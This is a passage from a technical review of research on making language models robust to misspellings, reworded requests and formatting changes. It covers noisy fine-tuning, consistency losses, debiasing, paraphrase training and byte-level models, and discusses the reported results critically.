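| No fine-tuning | 74.3 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| 0% | 74.3 | 68.9 | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| 25% | 74.4 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 52.4 |
| 50% | 74.4 | 69.1 | 67.0 | 54.8 |
| 75% | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 54.7 |
| 100% | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 53.8 |

On MMLU, training on noise gained 0.3 points over clean training and closed about 6% of the gap. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.6 to 0.7 points, so this result alone could be chance. But fully noisy training beat clean training on noisy questions in all eight comparisons (four models, each with and without worked examples in the prompt), by 0.1 to 1.4 points and by 0.6 on average, so the effect is probably real but small. The gain was largest for Llama 70B with worked examples, where noisy accuracy rose from 71.4 to 72.8, clean accuracy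 rose by half a point, and 13% of the gap closed.

On BBH, half-noisy training beat clean training by 4.2 points on noisy instructions and closed a quarter of the gap. But clean training had lowered the noisy score from 54.9 to 50.6, so the noisy examples only brought the model back to about where it was before fine-tuning. A developer who has to fine-tune anyway can use noisy examples to avoid that loss, but one who starts with a model that already follows instructions has no reason to expect a 4-point gain.

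The harm occurred only with this model and this way of prompting. Clean training raised the other three models' noisy BBH scores by 1.5 to 2.7 points. When Qwen 7B had to answer BBH questions without reasoning first, clean training raised its noisy score from 14.5 to 43.2, while half-noisy training raised it to only 41.9. Presumably the untuned model often failed to give its answer in the expected form, and any instruction tuning fixed that.

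A good score on clean questions doesn't show that noisy training has taught a model anything about typos. In the same study, Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on GPT4-Alpaca with the words of every instruction in random order. This model scored 62.3 on clean BBH questions, and one trained on readable instructions scored 60.9, a difference small enough to be chance. The untuned model scored 65.8. A model can evidently learn much of what this kind of training teaches, such as how a reply should look, even when the instructions are unreadable.

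The small gains have at least two other explanations. First, some of the damage was beyond repair. After fully noisy training, Llama 70B could still choose the right order of adjectives when the instruction asked "Which sntnc has the correct adjectivee order". It failed when the damage deleted "sentence" and "order", or turned "correct" into "following". The published scores combine all six kinds of damage, so they don't show how much the training helped with misspellings alone. Second, the models had already seen many kinds of imperfect text in pretraining, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add.

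The test used the same six kinds of damage as the training, so even the 0.6-point average may not carry over to new kinds of damage.

### Larger gains under heavier noise

Tao and colleagues, whose token-edit distances appeared earlier, found larger effects with random wrong letters. They continued training a group of language models on noisy text, changing only the upper layers, and measured how much noise altered each model's prediction of the next token. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the model's set of next-token probabilities after the clean text, Q the set after the noisy text, and M the average of the two, then:

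JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is based on KL, is 0 when noise doesn't change the model's prediction and about 0.69 when the predictions with and without noise have no token in common. With one character in ten replaced at random, noise-augmented training cut the average JS divergence from 0.30 to 0.17.

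Training on text with missing words instead of wrong letters also cut the score to 0.17. Of these experiments, this comes closest to testing a type of error left out of training. The model can't have learned to read wrong letters from this training, which contained none. It may have learned to rely less on any single word, or it may have become less responsive to its input. The second would also lower the score, because a model that made the same prediction for every text would get a perfect 0.

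Tao and colleagues saw an extreme case of this problem when they fine-tuned the last four layers of an already trained model on pairs of clean and noisy text. Noise changed the model's output less than before, but its accuracy on tasks fell to nearly 0%. With a learning rate ten times lower, so that each training step changed the weights less, the model kept its clean accuracy but gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy film reviews. Models that were already robust gained nothing. A drop in output change is therefore not enough to prove robustness, and testers should also check the answers.

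The researchers did check answers in a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with and without wrong letters in the inputs. The tasks were sorting news stories into four topics (AG-News) and judging whether a film review was positive (SST-2). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with ordinary fine-tuning before the arrow and fine-tuning with wrong letters after it.

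| Model and task | Clean | 10% of letters wrong | 30% of letters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5B, reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
| 7B with LoRA, news | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B with LoRA, reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

Accuracy on clean text fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four cases, although according to the paper's summary the training preserved clean performance. In those two cases, the noise-trained model was also worse at every noise level up to 20% and better only at 30%. At 30% noise, about 83% of five-letter words contain a wrong letter, far more than in ordinary typing.

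The 7B model on film reviews is the clear success. With 10% of letters wrong, the training closed about 63% of the gap without lowering the model's score on clean text. Nothing in the set-up explains why the same method lowered this model's score on news by 4 points. Some of the variation is probably chance, since scores sometimes rise by a point or two when the noise gets worse.

Tao and colleagues conclude that developers should add noise during instruction tuning, not afterwards. Their results don't fully support this, because the 7B model was already instruction-tuned when they fine-tuned it. The collapse may have had more to do with the learning rate and what the training rewarded.

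For assistants that search before answering, the same approach can improve the search step. Search systems often use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. Tao and colleagues trained one such model on pairs of matching sentences, replacing half the pairs with a clean sentence and a copy of it with wrong letters. When 10% of letters were wrong, the model's score for judging how similar two sentences are was 59% of its score on clean text, compared with 52% after ordinary training. The benefit was limited to the kind of noise used in training. Training on a mixture of wrong letters, neighbouring-key typos and missing words protected against wrong letters just as well and kept the model robust to missing words, so a mixture is the safer choice.

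### How many examples it takes

An older experiment suggests that adding more misspelled examples soon stops helping. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways and used LoRA to train BERT to fill in a missing word in each kind of altered text. They chose BERT partly because it is small and could not already have learned these artificial varieties. This table shows the percentage of missing tokens BERT filled in correctly for six of the alterations. Before this training, it scored 58.8% on ordinary text.

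| Alteration | Example | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap similar consonants | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Replace each letter with the next | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Drop grammatical endings | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Exchange prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Use a more specific word | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
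| Use the opposite word | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

The model's gains from fine-tuning leveled off for character changes, but new words and meanings needed much more data, and the model kept improving as more was added. On text with swapped consonants, fine-tuning on 2,641 sentences raised its score by 12.7 points, and ten times as many sentences added only another 3.5. On text with more specific words, the last tenfold increase in data added 20.1 points.

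The tokenizer may explain this. A changed spelling splits a familiar token into unrelated pieces, so BERT has to learn each changed word almost separately. A word with a new meaning often stays whole, so BERT can learn to treat it as another word it already knows, but the training data needs enough sentences to include each such word.

These alterations are more regular than typing errors, since every "b" becomes a "p". A model that fails to learn a fixed rule seems unlikely to do better with random slips. But real typos leave most words intact, and current models are much better than BERT at working out a word from its pieces. The plateau therefore may not apply to today's assistants, but it is a reason to test a small set of examples first.

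The Sheffield results allow a rough check on newer models. Corrupting 25% of the examples gave about 5,100 misspelled instructions, and corrupting all of them gave about 20,500. On noisy MMLU questions with worked examples, the larger number improved scores by 0.1 points more than the smaller one for Qwen 7B and 0.3 for Llama 8B, which is close to a plateau. The difference was 1.6 points for Llama 70B, so the larger model may have had more to learn from the extra examples. The comparison is inexact because the number of clean examples fell as the number of corrupted ones rose, and misspelling was only one of the six kinds of damage.

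The two studies also compared corrupting different shares of the training examples. Srivastava and Chiang found that altering every training sentence beat altering half of them by 4.2 points on average. But they tested only on altered text, so their results wouldn't show whether a model had forgotten ordinary spelling. In the Sheffield study, no share was best for every model, and the differences between 50% and 100% were mostly under a point or so. Half is a sensible starting point for an assistant that gets mostly clean messages, because the model still practices on clean text in the other half.

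Errors added to the training set should not include features of a dialect. Dropping the ending from "she works" happens to be harmless, because the same answer suits a hurried writer and a speaker of AAE. But "she be working" means that she works regularly, and a program that treats all AAE grammar as damaged standard English would pair it with an answer about the present moment. The model would then be trained on the wrong meaning, even though the message reached it unaltered.

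### Errors that make another word

Developers can also collect errors from people instead of generating them all with a program. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a small training set built this way. When native speakers sent questions containing errors to an earlier Jais model, it almost always interpreted them correctly. The exception was an error that produced another real word. One question was about the physical benefits of *al-siyām* (fasting), but a changed letter turned the word into *al-sayyād* (the hunter), and the model explained the benefits of hunting.

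The Jais team built the set as follows:

1. Native speakers wrote 1,392 prompts. Of these, 893 contained misspellings or false assumptions, including real-word errors, missing dots on letters, words run together, and dialect mixed into standard Arabic. The other 499 posed moral or practical dilemmas.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote five variants of each, and the team kept 6,000 after removing near-duplicates.
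3. The same model answered each prompt once, writing out its reasoning for half of them.
4. Three other models judged whether each answer addressed the intended question, and the team discarded the 14.5% that failed.
5. People checked 100 of the remaining 5,131 examples and found 97 correct.

The set made up only 0.007% of the tokens in the fine-tuning stage. This is a practical way to collect natural errors, but the answers came from a model that had read the damaged prompt. If that model misread the hardest errors, the judges would have thrown those examples out, leaving mostly errors that a model could already handle. Where a clean version of the prompt exists, a developer can avoid this problem with the basic recipe, which is to generate the answer from the clean version and pair it with the damaged prompt.

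Dialect also needs separate handling in a fine-tuning set that contains misspellings and a mixture of dialect and standard Arabic. The goal is to answer the intended question rather than to turn the dialect into standard Arabic.

Some misspellings can't be resolved. One example in *Jais 3* asks how the growth of startups in Riyadh compares with trends in "Duba", which could be a misspelling of Dubai or the name of a Saudi city. The Jais team built a second set for these cases, with 10,000 prompts in English and Arabic and two responses to each. The instructions for writing the responses were to assume the most likely meaning when that was safe and to ask the user when a wrong guess could make the answer unhelpful. Each prompt also had labels for how hard the meaning was to recover and whether an assistant should ask.

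The team left this second set out because the final model no longer had the weakness the set was meant to fix. Broader training had apparently fixed it already. The 5,131 examples that stayed in could also have been unnecessary, but *Jais 3* doesn't compare models trained with and without them. Before building a large set, a developer should check whether the current model still makes the errors, and then run that comparison.

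### Subtracting the average effect of noise

Fine-tuning on noisy prompts doesn't always improve robustness. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, cite a comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues (2025) in which LoRA, even with varied prompts in its training data, brought no consistent gain across 52 tasks. Zhou and colleagues propose an adjustment called debiasing, which takes less computation. "Bias" here means the average amount by which noise shifts a value inside the model.

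Suppose a model calls a film review positive if its score is above 0, and typos lower scores by 2 on average. A positive review with a clean score of +1 then gets −1, and the model misjudges it. Adding 2 to every score puts this right. But it also moves a clean negative review from −1 to +1, which creates a new error. In general, if M(x) is the value for a clean input and M(x + δ) the value for a noisy one, the average shift and the corrected value are:

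b = average of M(x + δ) − M(x)

M*(x) = M(x) − b

To limit the harm to clean inputs, the researchers also tried a correction that varies with the input. A linear formula predicts the shift from the model's internal values, so the correction can be large for a noisy message and small for a clean one. The developer fits the formula to pairs of clean and noisy prompts and doesn't need the right answers. The fit can be calculated directly, without lengthy training, and the correction adds almost no computation when the model runs.

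Zhou and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose tasks on which a model scored at least 70% on clean prompts and lost more than 1% on altered ones. The table shows averages for changes to the text, which included keyboard typos, invisible or look-alike characters, and added markup. Losses are percentages of the model's original clean accuracy.

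| Model | Lost to the changes | Share of that loss recovered | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

The correction recovered more than half the loss in every model, but it also reduced accuracy on clean prompts. For Llama, clean prompts lost 16.4% of the original accuracy, while noisy prompts regained only about 14%. For Olmo, the loss was about 13% and the gain about 14%. By a rough calculation from these averages, the correction would help an assistant overall only if at least 40% to 55% or so of its users' messages contained changes like these. The researchers report a net improvement over clean and noisy prompts combined, but that seems to be because they made 200 noisy versions of each example.

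The method did better when the changes affected only the layout of the prompt, such as its separators. It recovered 93.4% of the accuracy Qwen had lost, but reduced accuracy on clean prompts by 2.9%. For Llama, it recovered only 20.1% on average, with enormous differences between tasks. The test layouts differed from those used to fit the correction, so these results show that it can carry over to new variations of the same general kind.

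Debiasing works when noise shifts the model's scores in a consistent direction and this shift causes the wrong answers. If typos lower the scores of positive reviews and raise those of negative ones, no single correction fixes both. If the noise improves accuracy, as it did on a few tasks, removing its effect can lower accuracy. The researchers also expect the method to work best when the model's internal values for a task vary in only a few independent ways. In their tasks, four or five accounted for most of the variation. A developer can adjust the correction to better protect accuracy on clean prompts, but it then recovers less on noisy ones. The method requires full access to the model.

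An assistant writes whole replies instead of choosing a label, so the correction has to act earlier, on the values in the model's intermediate layers. In a preliminary test on Qwen, altering the text lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 34.3 points. Correcting the values at layer 8 recovered 69% of that loss, while correcting them at layer 32 made accuracy much worse. Results on factual questions followed the same pattern. This fits the earlier evidence that models put broken words back together in their early layers, because by the later layers a misread word has already affected the rest of the computation.

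## Fine-tuning on many wordings of the same request

Even with correct spelling, users word the same request in different ways. A developer can prepare a model for this by fine-tuning it on several wordings of each request, all paired with the same answer.

Most research on this remedy varies the prompt template, the fixed text that a developer puts around each question. In one test question, the model reads "My view of the movie screen was blocked" and must choose which of two events caused it. One template includes "What's the best option?" and another begins "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative", but the sentence about the screen stays the same in both. A user who reworded the question would change that sentence too, perhaps to "I couldn't see the film".

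A developer who writes the template can test ten versions and keep the best one without any training. Developers can't choose how users word their requests, so training is more useful for handling that variation. But a model that handles new templates may still fail on new wordings of the question itself.

### Three training losses

The simplest method is to mix the wordings into the training data. Write ℓ(x, y) for the fine-tuning loss from the previous section, with prompt x and answer y. With K wordings of the same request, the loss is:

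mixing loss = (1/K) × [ℓ(x₁, y) + ... + ℓ(x_K, y)]

Nothing in this formula compares one wording with another. The model becomes consistent only by learning to answer each of them correctly.

PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning, adds a penalty for giving different outputs to equivalent prompts:

PPCL loss = ℓ(x₁, y) + ℓ(x₂, y) + λ × JS(p₁ ‖ p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's next-token probabilities for the two wordings, averaged over the tokens of the answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when p₁ and p₂ match, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms are needed because the penalty would be zero for a model that gave the same wrong answer to both wordings.

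CoIN, or contrastive instruction tuning, works on the model's internal states. It pulls together the states for two wordings of the same question and pushes apart the states for different questions. If h is the state for one question, h⁺ the state for the same question in other words, and each h⁻ the state for a different question, CoIN adds this term to the ordinary loss:

contrastive loss = −log [ e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / (e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

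The similarity s is 1 when two states point in the same direction, and a small τ, such as 0.05, magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose h has a similarity of 0.8 to each of two different questions. If its similarity to its rewording is 0.9, the loss is about 0.24. If that similarity falls to 0.7, the loss rises to about 2.8.

### A controlled comparison

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared these methods on four pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, whose tasks did not appear in training. Each dataset had several human-written templates, which differed in phrasing, structure and sometimes the order of the answer options.

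The researchers also varied how they grouped the wordings into batches. A batch is the set of examples used to calculate one update to the weights. Each cell below gives the score with the best template for each test dataset, then with the worst. The scores are ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of a reply match the reference answer.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
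|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording only | 0.629 / 0.210 | 0.618 / 0.308 | 0.753 / 0.416 | 0.730 / 0.519 |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 0.623 / 0.310 | 0.632 / 0.406 | 0.770 / 0.485 | 0.721 / 0.458 |
| Many wordings, one per batch | 0.634 / 0.363 | 0.648 / 0.449 | 0.760 / 0.462 | 0.723 / 0.493 |
| Many wordings, all in one batch | 0.608 / 0.379 | 0.627 / 0.452 | 0.758 / 0.467 | 0.726 / 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.639 / 0.316 | 0.605 / 0.368 | 0.751 / 0.480 | 0.741 / 0.470 |
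| CoIN | 0.613 / 0.302 | 0.607 / 0.392 | 0.774 / 0.480 | 0.720 / 0.530 |

Training on every wording, with one wording per batch, raised the worst score of Llama3.2-1B from 0.210 to 0.363. A little of this gain came from the extra training steps that using every wording requires. Five passes over a single wording, which took about as many steps, raised the score to 0.242, so the variety of wordings accounts for about four-fifths of the gain.

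PPCL and CoIN rarely beat simple mixing. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B, and it was the only method that did not lower the worst score on Llama3.1-8B. Llama3.1-8B already did fairly well with its worst templates after training on one wording, so it had less to gain.

Every method left a large spread between the best and worst templates, which Sadrieh and Štefánik put at 40% to 57% of the average score. Judging by their published scores, training on one wording left the 57% spread, and the methods that used many wordings left 40% to 47%.

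Much of the improvement seems to come from learning how to phrase an answer. The researchers also scored the models by which possible answer each one gave the highest probability, so that the form of the reply no longer mattered. On this measure, training with one wording per batch raised Llama3.2-1B's worst score only from 40.3% to 41.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B's did not rise. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer ROUGE-L because assistants have to write their answers. A reply in the wrong form is a failure if a program has to read it, but a person may hardly notice.

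No template in this study is the clean version, so the best-template score is the closest measure of accuracy on clean inputs. Fine-tuning with one wording per batch raised the best-template score by 0.5 to 3.0 points on three models and lowered it by 0.7 on Llama3.1-8B. The change ranged from −2.1 to +0.9 points with all the wordings in one batch, from −1.3 to +1.1 with PPCL, and from −1.6 to +2.1 with CoIN.

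Worked examples in the prompt may be enough for a strong model. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a worst score of 0.469 when each prompt included four solved examples of the same task, close to the 0.485 it reached after shuffled training. But the examples make every request longer, whereas a developer has to train the model only once.

### Why the added losses seldom helped

CoIN made the model's states more similar across wordings of the same question, but mainly at the end of the answer rather than before the reply, where it was needed. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar the states were for two wordings of one question than for different questions. After the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.06 for any other method. After the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its reply, CoIN was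 at most 0.03 ahead on the Qwen models and behind the best mixing method on the Llama models.

This is likely because the different questions in CoIN's training groups also have different answers. The model can lower the loss by sorting its internal states by the answer it has just read, which doesn't help before it has an answer.

PPCL's effect did not carry over to new tasks. On held-out questions from the training datasets, the divergence between Llama3.2-1B's outputs for equivalent prompts was 0.109 after training on one wording, 0.033 with one wording per batch and 0.024 with PPCL. Mixing wordings without PPCL removed most of the divergence. On the unseen tasks, the figures were 0.070, 0.080 and 0.088, so the model trained on one wording gave the most similar outputs, even though its worst score was the lowest of the three.

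### Conflicting gradients

To update a model, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the desired answer more likely. Different wordings of a question produce different gradients. If one wording's gradient would raise a weight by 3 and another's would lower it by 2, their average raises it by only 0.5.

Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% of the trained weights in Llama3.1-8B. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18% to 20% of their size. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which fits the idea that it comes from the surface form of the prompt. But the percentages overstate the disagreement, because a weight counts as conflicting even if only one wording differs from the rest. Five gradients with random signs would conflict on about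 94% of the weights.

The researchers use this conflict to explain why putting all the wordings in one batch did not work better. Compared with using one wording per batch, it narrowed the spread between Llama3.2-1B's best and worst scores by 0.042, with 0.026 coming from a lower best score and 0.016 from a higher worst score. On Qwen3-0.6B, the spread narrowed by 0.024, and 0.021 of that came from a lower best score. When the wordings cancel each other out, the model presumably keeps what helps with all of them and loses some of what it would have learned from its best ones. Compared with training on a single wording, however, putting all the wordings in one batch narrowed the spread mostly by raising the worst score.

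Conflicting gradients can't be the whole explanation. Shuffled batches also mix wordings, yet compared with putting all wordings of a question in one batch, they gave a lower worst score on both small models and a higher one on Qwen3-8B. A batch with eight wordings of each question also fits only an eighth as many different questions, which could hold back learning even if the gradients didn't conflict.

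Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested the diagnosis more directly by removing the conflict during training. The method, Prompt-TIES, replaces the usual averaging:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each wording, and set all but its largest values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and choose the direction of the total.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

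A variant called Prompt-DARE drops values at random in the first step and scales up the rest. On models trained without LoRA, the two methods nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Simple mixing still gave the highest average accuracy, so the conflict seems to affect consistency more than overall performance. Both methods also need more memory because they hold a gradient for every wording at once.

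Sadrieh measured variation on individual questions because averages can hide it. Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one template and only the second with another. Both templates average 50%, but switching between them changes both answers. In the thesis, this interaction between template and question accounts for 54% of the variation on individual questions, so choosing the template with the best average still leaves much of the inconsistency.

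### NVIDIA's recipe

NVIDIA used many wordings of the same request to train Nemotron, its family of open language models. In tests of early versions, accuracy varied by up to 15 points with the phrasing of the instructions. In an example from NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, accuracy on the same questions was 82% with "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?". NVIDIA attributes the variation to training data that always used the same instruction. The models could solve the problems but put their answers in the wrong format when the instruction changed.

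The recipe for multiple-choice questions works as follows:

1. People write ten answer formats and five short instructions, which make 50 combinations.
2. A program picks a combination and a random style for it, choosing the tone, strictness, length, type of sentence, subject area and position of the question. There are 3,240 possible styles.
3. A language model writes a prompt to match, and further model calls check that it asks for the right format and reads coherently. About 15% to 20% of the prompts fail at least one of these checks, and the program discards them.
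4. When the program assembles the training data, it gives each question the standard instruction with a probability of 25% and a varied one with a probability of 75%.

Each question gets only one instruction, so the recipe does not lengthen training. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, report that after NVIDIA used the recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano, prompt-related variation fell by roughly half on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They don't give the accuracies behind that figure.

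NVIDIA also gives no scores to show whether this training lowers performance on the standard format. It states only that a 25% share of the standard format was enough to keep that performance strong, and that a share as low as 5% would give the model too little practice with it.

NVIDIA's result looks better than Sadrieh and Štefánik's partly because the test was easier. NVIDIA tested its model on new instructions for familiar kinds of question, while Sadrieh and Štefánik tested whether robustness carried over to kinds of task not included in their model's training. NVIDIA also used about a thousand generated prompts, compared with 4 to 12 templates per training dataset in the other study. The two studies also used different measures, and halving the variation does not necessarily halve the gap between the best and worst prompts.

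### Punctuation, layout and larger models

A template's formatting can also change while its words stay the same. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) varied capitalization, spacing, separators and answer-option labels across 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested eight models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an untuned model with two worked examples in the prompt.

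LoRA training on varied formats made the models much more accurate, but it significantly reduced the spread between formats for only one of the eight models, and increased it for another. Adding a consistency penalty like PPCL's gave a wider spread and lower accuracy than LoRA alone. The gain in accuracy also depended on training with examples of the tested tasks. Training on an outside dataset lowered accuracy below the baseline, so this method can substantially reduce accuracy on clean prompts if the training data doesn't match what users ask.

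Batch calibration, which involves no training, worked better. It averages the model's log-probability for each answer label over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from each prediction. If a format biases the model towards "yes", the subtraction cancels that bias. Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and improved average accuracy on all of them. But it assumes that the labels are about equally common, and its performance fell more than any other method's when 90% of the questions had the same answer. It also can't be used for free-form replies.

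How the model answered also made a large difference. The standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across formats was about 16 points when it wrote out its answers, but about 1.5 points when a program compared the probabilities of the possible answers. As in Sadrieh and Štefánik's study, much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how the model expresses its answer.

Larger models' accuracy depended much less on the prompt's format. Across ten of the tasks, the gap between the best and worst formats averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On some individual tasks, the two large models still varied by 8 to 10 points. Asking each question in several formats and taking the majority answer reduced their average gaps to 1.8 and 2.8 points and raised accuracy by 0.1 points for both. This method doesn't reduce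 accuracy on clean prompts and works with any commercial assistant, but it needs a separate call for every format.

### When the question itself changes

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) presents RobustAlpaca, a test made up of 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them. The paraphrases that produced the worst replies tended to be further from the original request in the model's internal states, although the correlation was modest (0.36).

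Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), imitates such paraphrases without writing any text. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the model fixed and find a change δ to its internal state for a request. Make δ as large as possible without changing the loss on the right answer by more than a small amount ε.
2. Keep δ fixed and train the model to give the right answer despite it.

The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the request's meaning, because changing that meaning would make the right answer much less probable.

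The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's reply to GPT-4's reply to the original request. The last column uses only the worst reply to each request.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Original wording | Average | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1% | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| With 10,000 added paraphrases | 11.5% | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| With a consistency loss | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
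| LAP | 12.6% | 15.5% | 2.0% |

LAP improved the worst result by about half a point but lowered the result on the original wording by 2.5 points. The other two methods lowered the latter by 3.6 and 4.3 points. On another model, Mistral-7B, all three methods improved the result on the original wording, LAP by 3.2 points. LAP had little effect on general knowledge tests, where average accuracy rose by 0.6 points on Llama and fell by 0.4 on Mistral.

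These gains are too small to rely on. In another experiment with LAP on the same Llama model and test, the worst result was 5.0% instead of 2.0%, so a different run or different settings apparently mattered more than the method.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write difficult paraphrases of factual questions. They first rewarded it for paraphrases that kept the question's meaning and differed from one another, then added a reward when a paraphrase caused another model to answer wrongly. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and those that failed earned no reward.

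GPT-5 correctly answered 55% of the questions in one dataset in their original form. Of these, it got 9.9% wrong when given a single paraphrase, and 26.0% wrong at least once when given five. Some of these failures may have occurred because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning. Such a change is an easy way to produce a wrong answer, and the reward favours it whenever the judge misses it. People may also rarely word their questions the way these paraphrases do.

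Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases and tested it on eight new wordings of each question, discarding any that changed the meaning. The results below are for test paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3. A different model wrote the training paraphrases, so the results show that the benefit was not limited to that model's style. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, and PopQA is a separate set.

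| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQuestions, before → after | PopQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual paraphrases answered correctly | 21.6% → 26.3% | 15.9% → 17.9% |
| Questions with every paraphrase correct | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Questions with at least one paraphrase correct | 42.0% → 36.0% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The model became much more consistent, and slightly more accurate on the average paraphrase. The gap between the last two rows shrank by about half on SimpleQuestions and a third on PopQA. It shrank partly because the last row fell, as the model now got some questions wrong in every wording that it had previously got right in at least one.

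These results cover only paraphrases, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning reduces performance on clean inputs. The comparison is also with an untuned model, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from fine-tuning on factual questions in their original wording.

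## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

Fine-tuning on typos or on many wordings does not change the tokenizer, so a misspelled word still reaches the model in unfamiliar pieces. A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary of pieces. It reads text the way computers store it, as a series of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). In English, each letter, space or punctuation mark normally takes one byte.

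### Why bytes should help, and why they cost more

| Text | Bytes |
|---|---|
| doctor | 100 111 99 116 111 114 |
| doctro | 100 111 99 116 114 111 |

A byte-level model reads "doctor" as six numbers, one for each letter. The typo "doctro" swaps the last two and leaves the other four in place. A tokenizer would replace the single token for "doctor" with pieces that may be rare in training text, whereas every letter appears constantly in a byte-level model's training data.

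The drawback of reading bytes is that the model has to process longer sequences. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, put the average Llama 3 token at 4.4 bytes, so a model that runs all its layers on every byte takes 4.4 times as many steps to read the same text. Its attention mechanism, which compares each position with earlier ones, makes about 19 times as many comparisons (4.4 squared). In large models, most of the computation happens in other layers that handle each position separately, so the total rises by a factor nearer to 4 than to 19. Some languages need more computation than others because their words take more bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 bytes per word in English and 7.72 in Farsi, whose letters take two bytes each.

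ByT5 is a byte-level model from 2022. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, it handled noise better than token models and was competitive with them using a quarter of the data, but it needed an extremely large amount of compute to run.

With a fixed computing budget, a plain byte-level model has to be smaller than a token model. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared a token model of 760 million parameters with a byte-level model that used the same computation per byte and so had only 210 million. Average accuracy on seven clean benchmarks was 53.3% for the token model and 44.1% for the byte-level model. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, the token model scored 54.5% on clean text and 30.9% on noisy text, while the byte-level model scored 40.5% and 30.7%. The byte-level model's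 gap between clean and noisy text was 58% smaller, but only because it did worse on clean text.

### How BLT and H-Net group bytes

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), developed at Meta, and Hwang and colleagues' H-Net lower the cost by running most of their layers on groups of bytes, called patches. BLT works like this:

1. A small byte-level language model reads the text and estimates how uncertain each next byte is.
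2. BLT starts a new patch where the uncertainty jumps.
3. A small network reads the bytes and condenses each patch into one vector.
4. The large main network processes one vector per patch.
5. Another small network turns the main network's output back into bytes.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next bytes, and p is the probability of each. Suppose that after "The doct" the small model gives "o" a probability of 0.98 and one other letter 0.02, so the entropy is about 0.1. If eight letters are equally likely after "The doctor ", the entropy is about 2.1. The rise of 2.0 exceeds BLT's threshold of 0.6, so the next word starts a new patch. The main network therefore runs where the next byte is hard to predict, and the small networks fill in predictable endings.

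BLT's patches averaged about 4.5 bytes in training, close to the length of a Llama 3 token, so its main network took about as many steps as a token model would.

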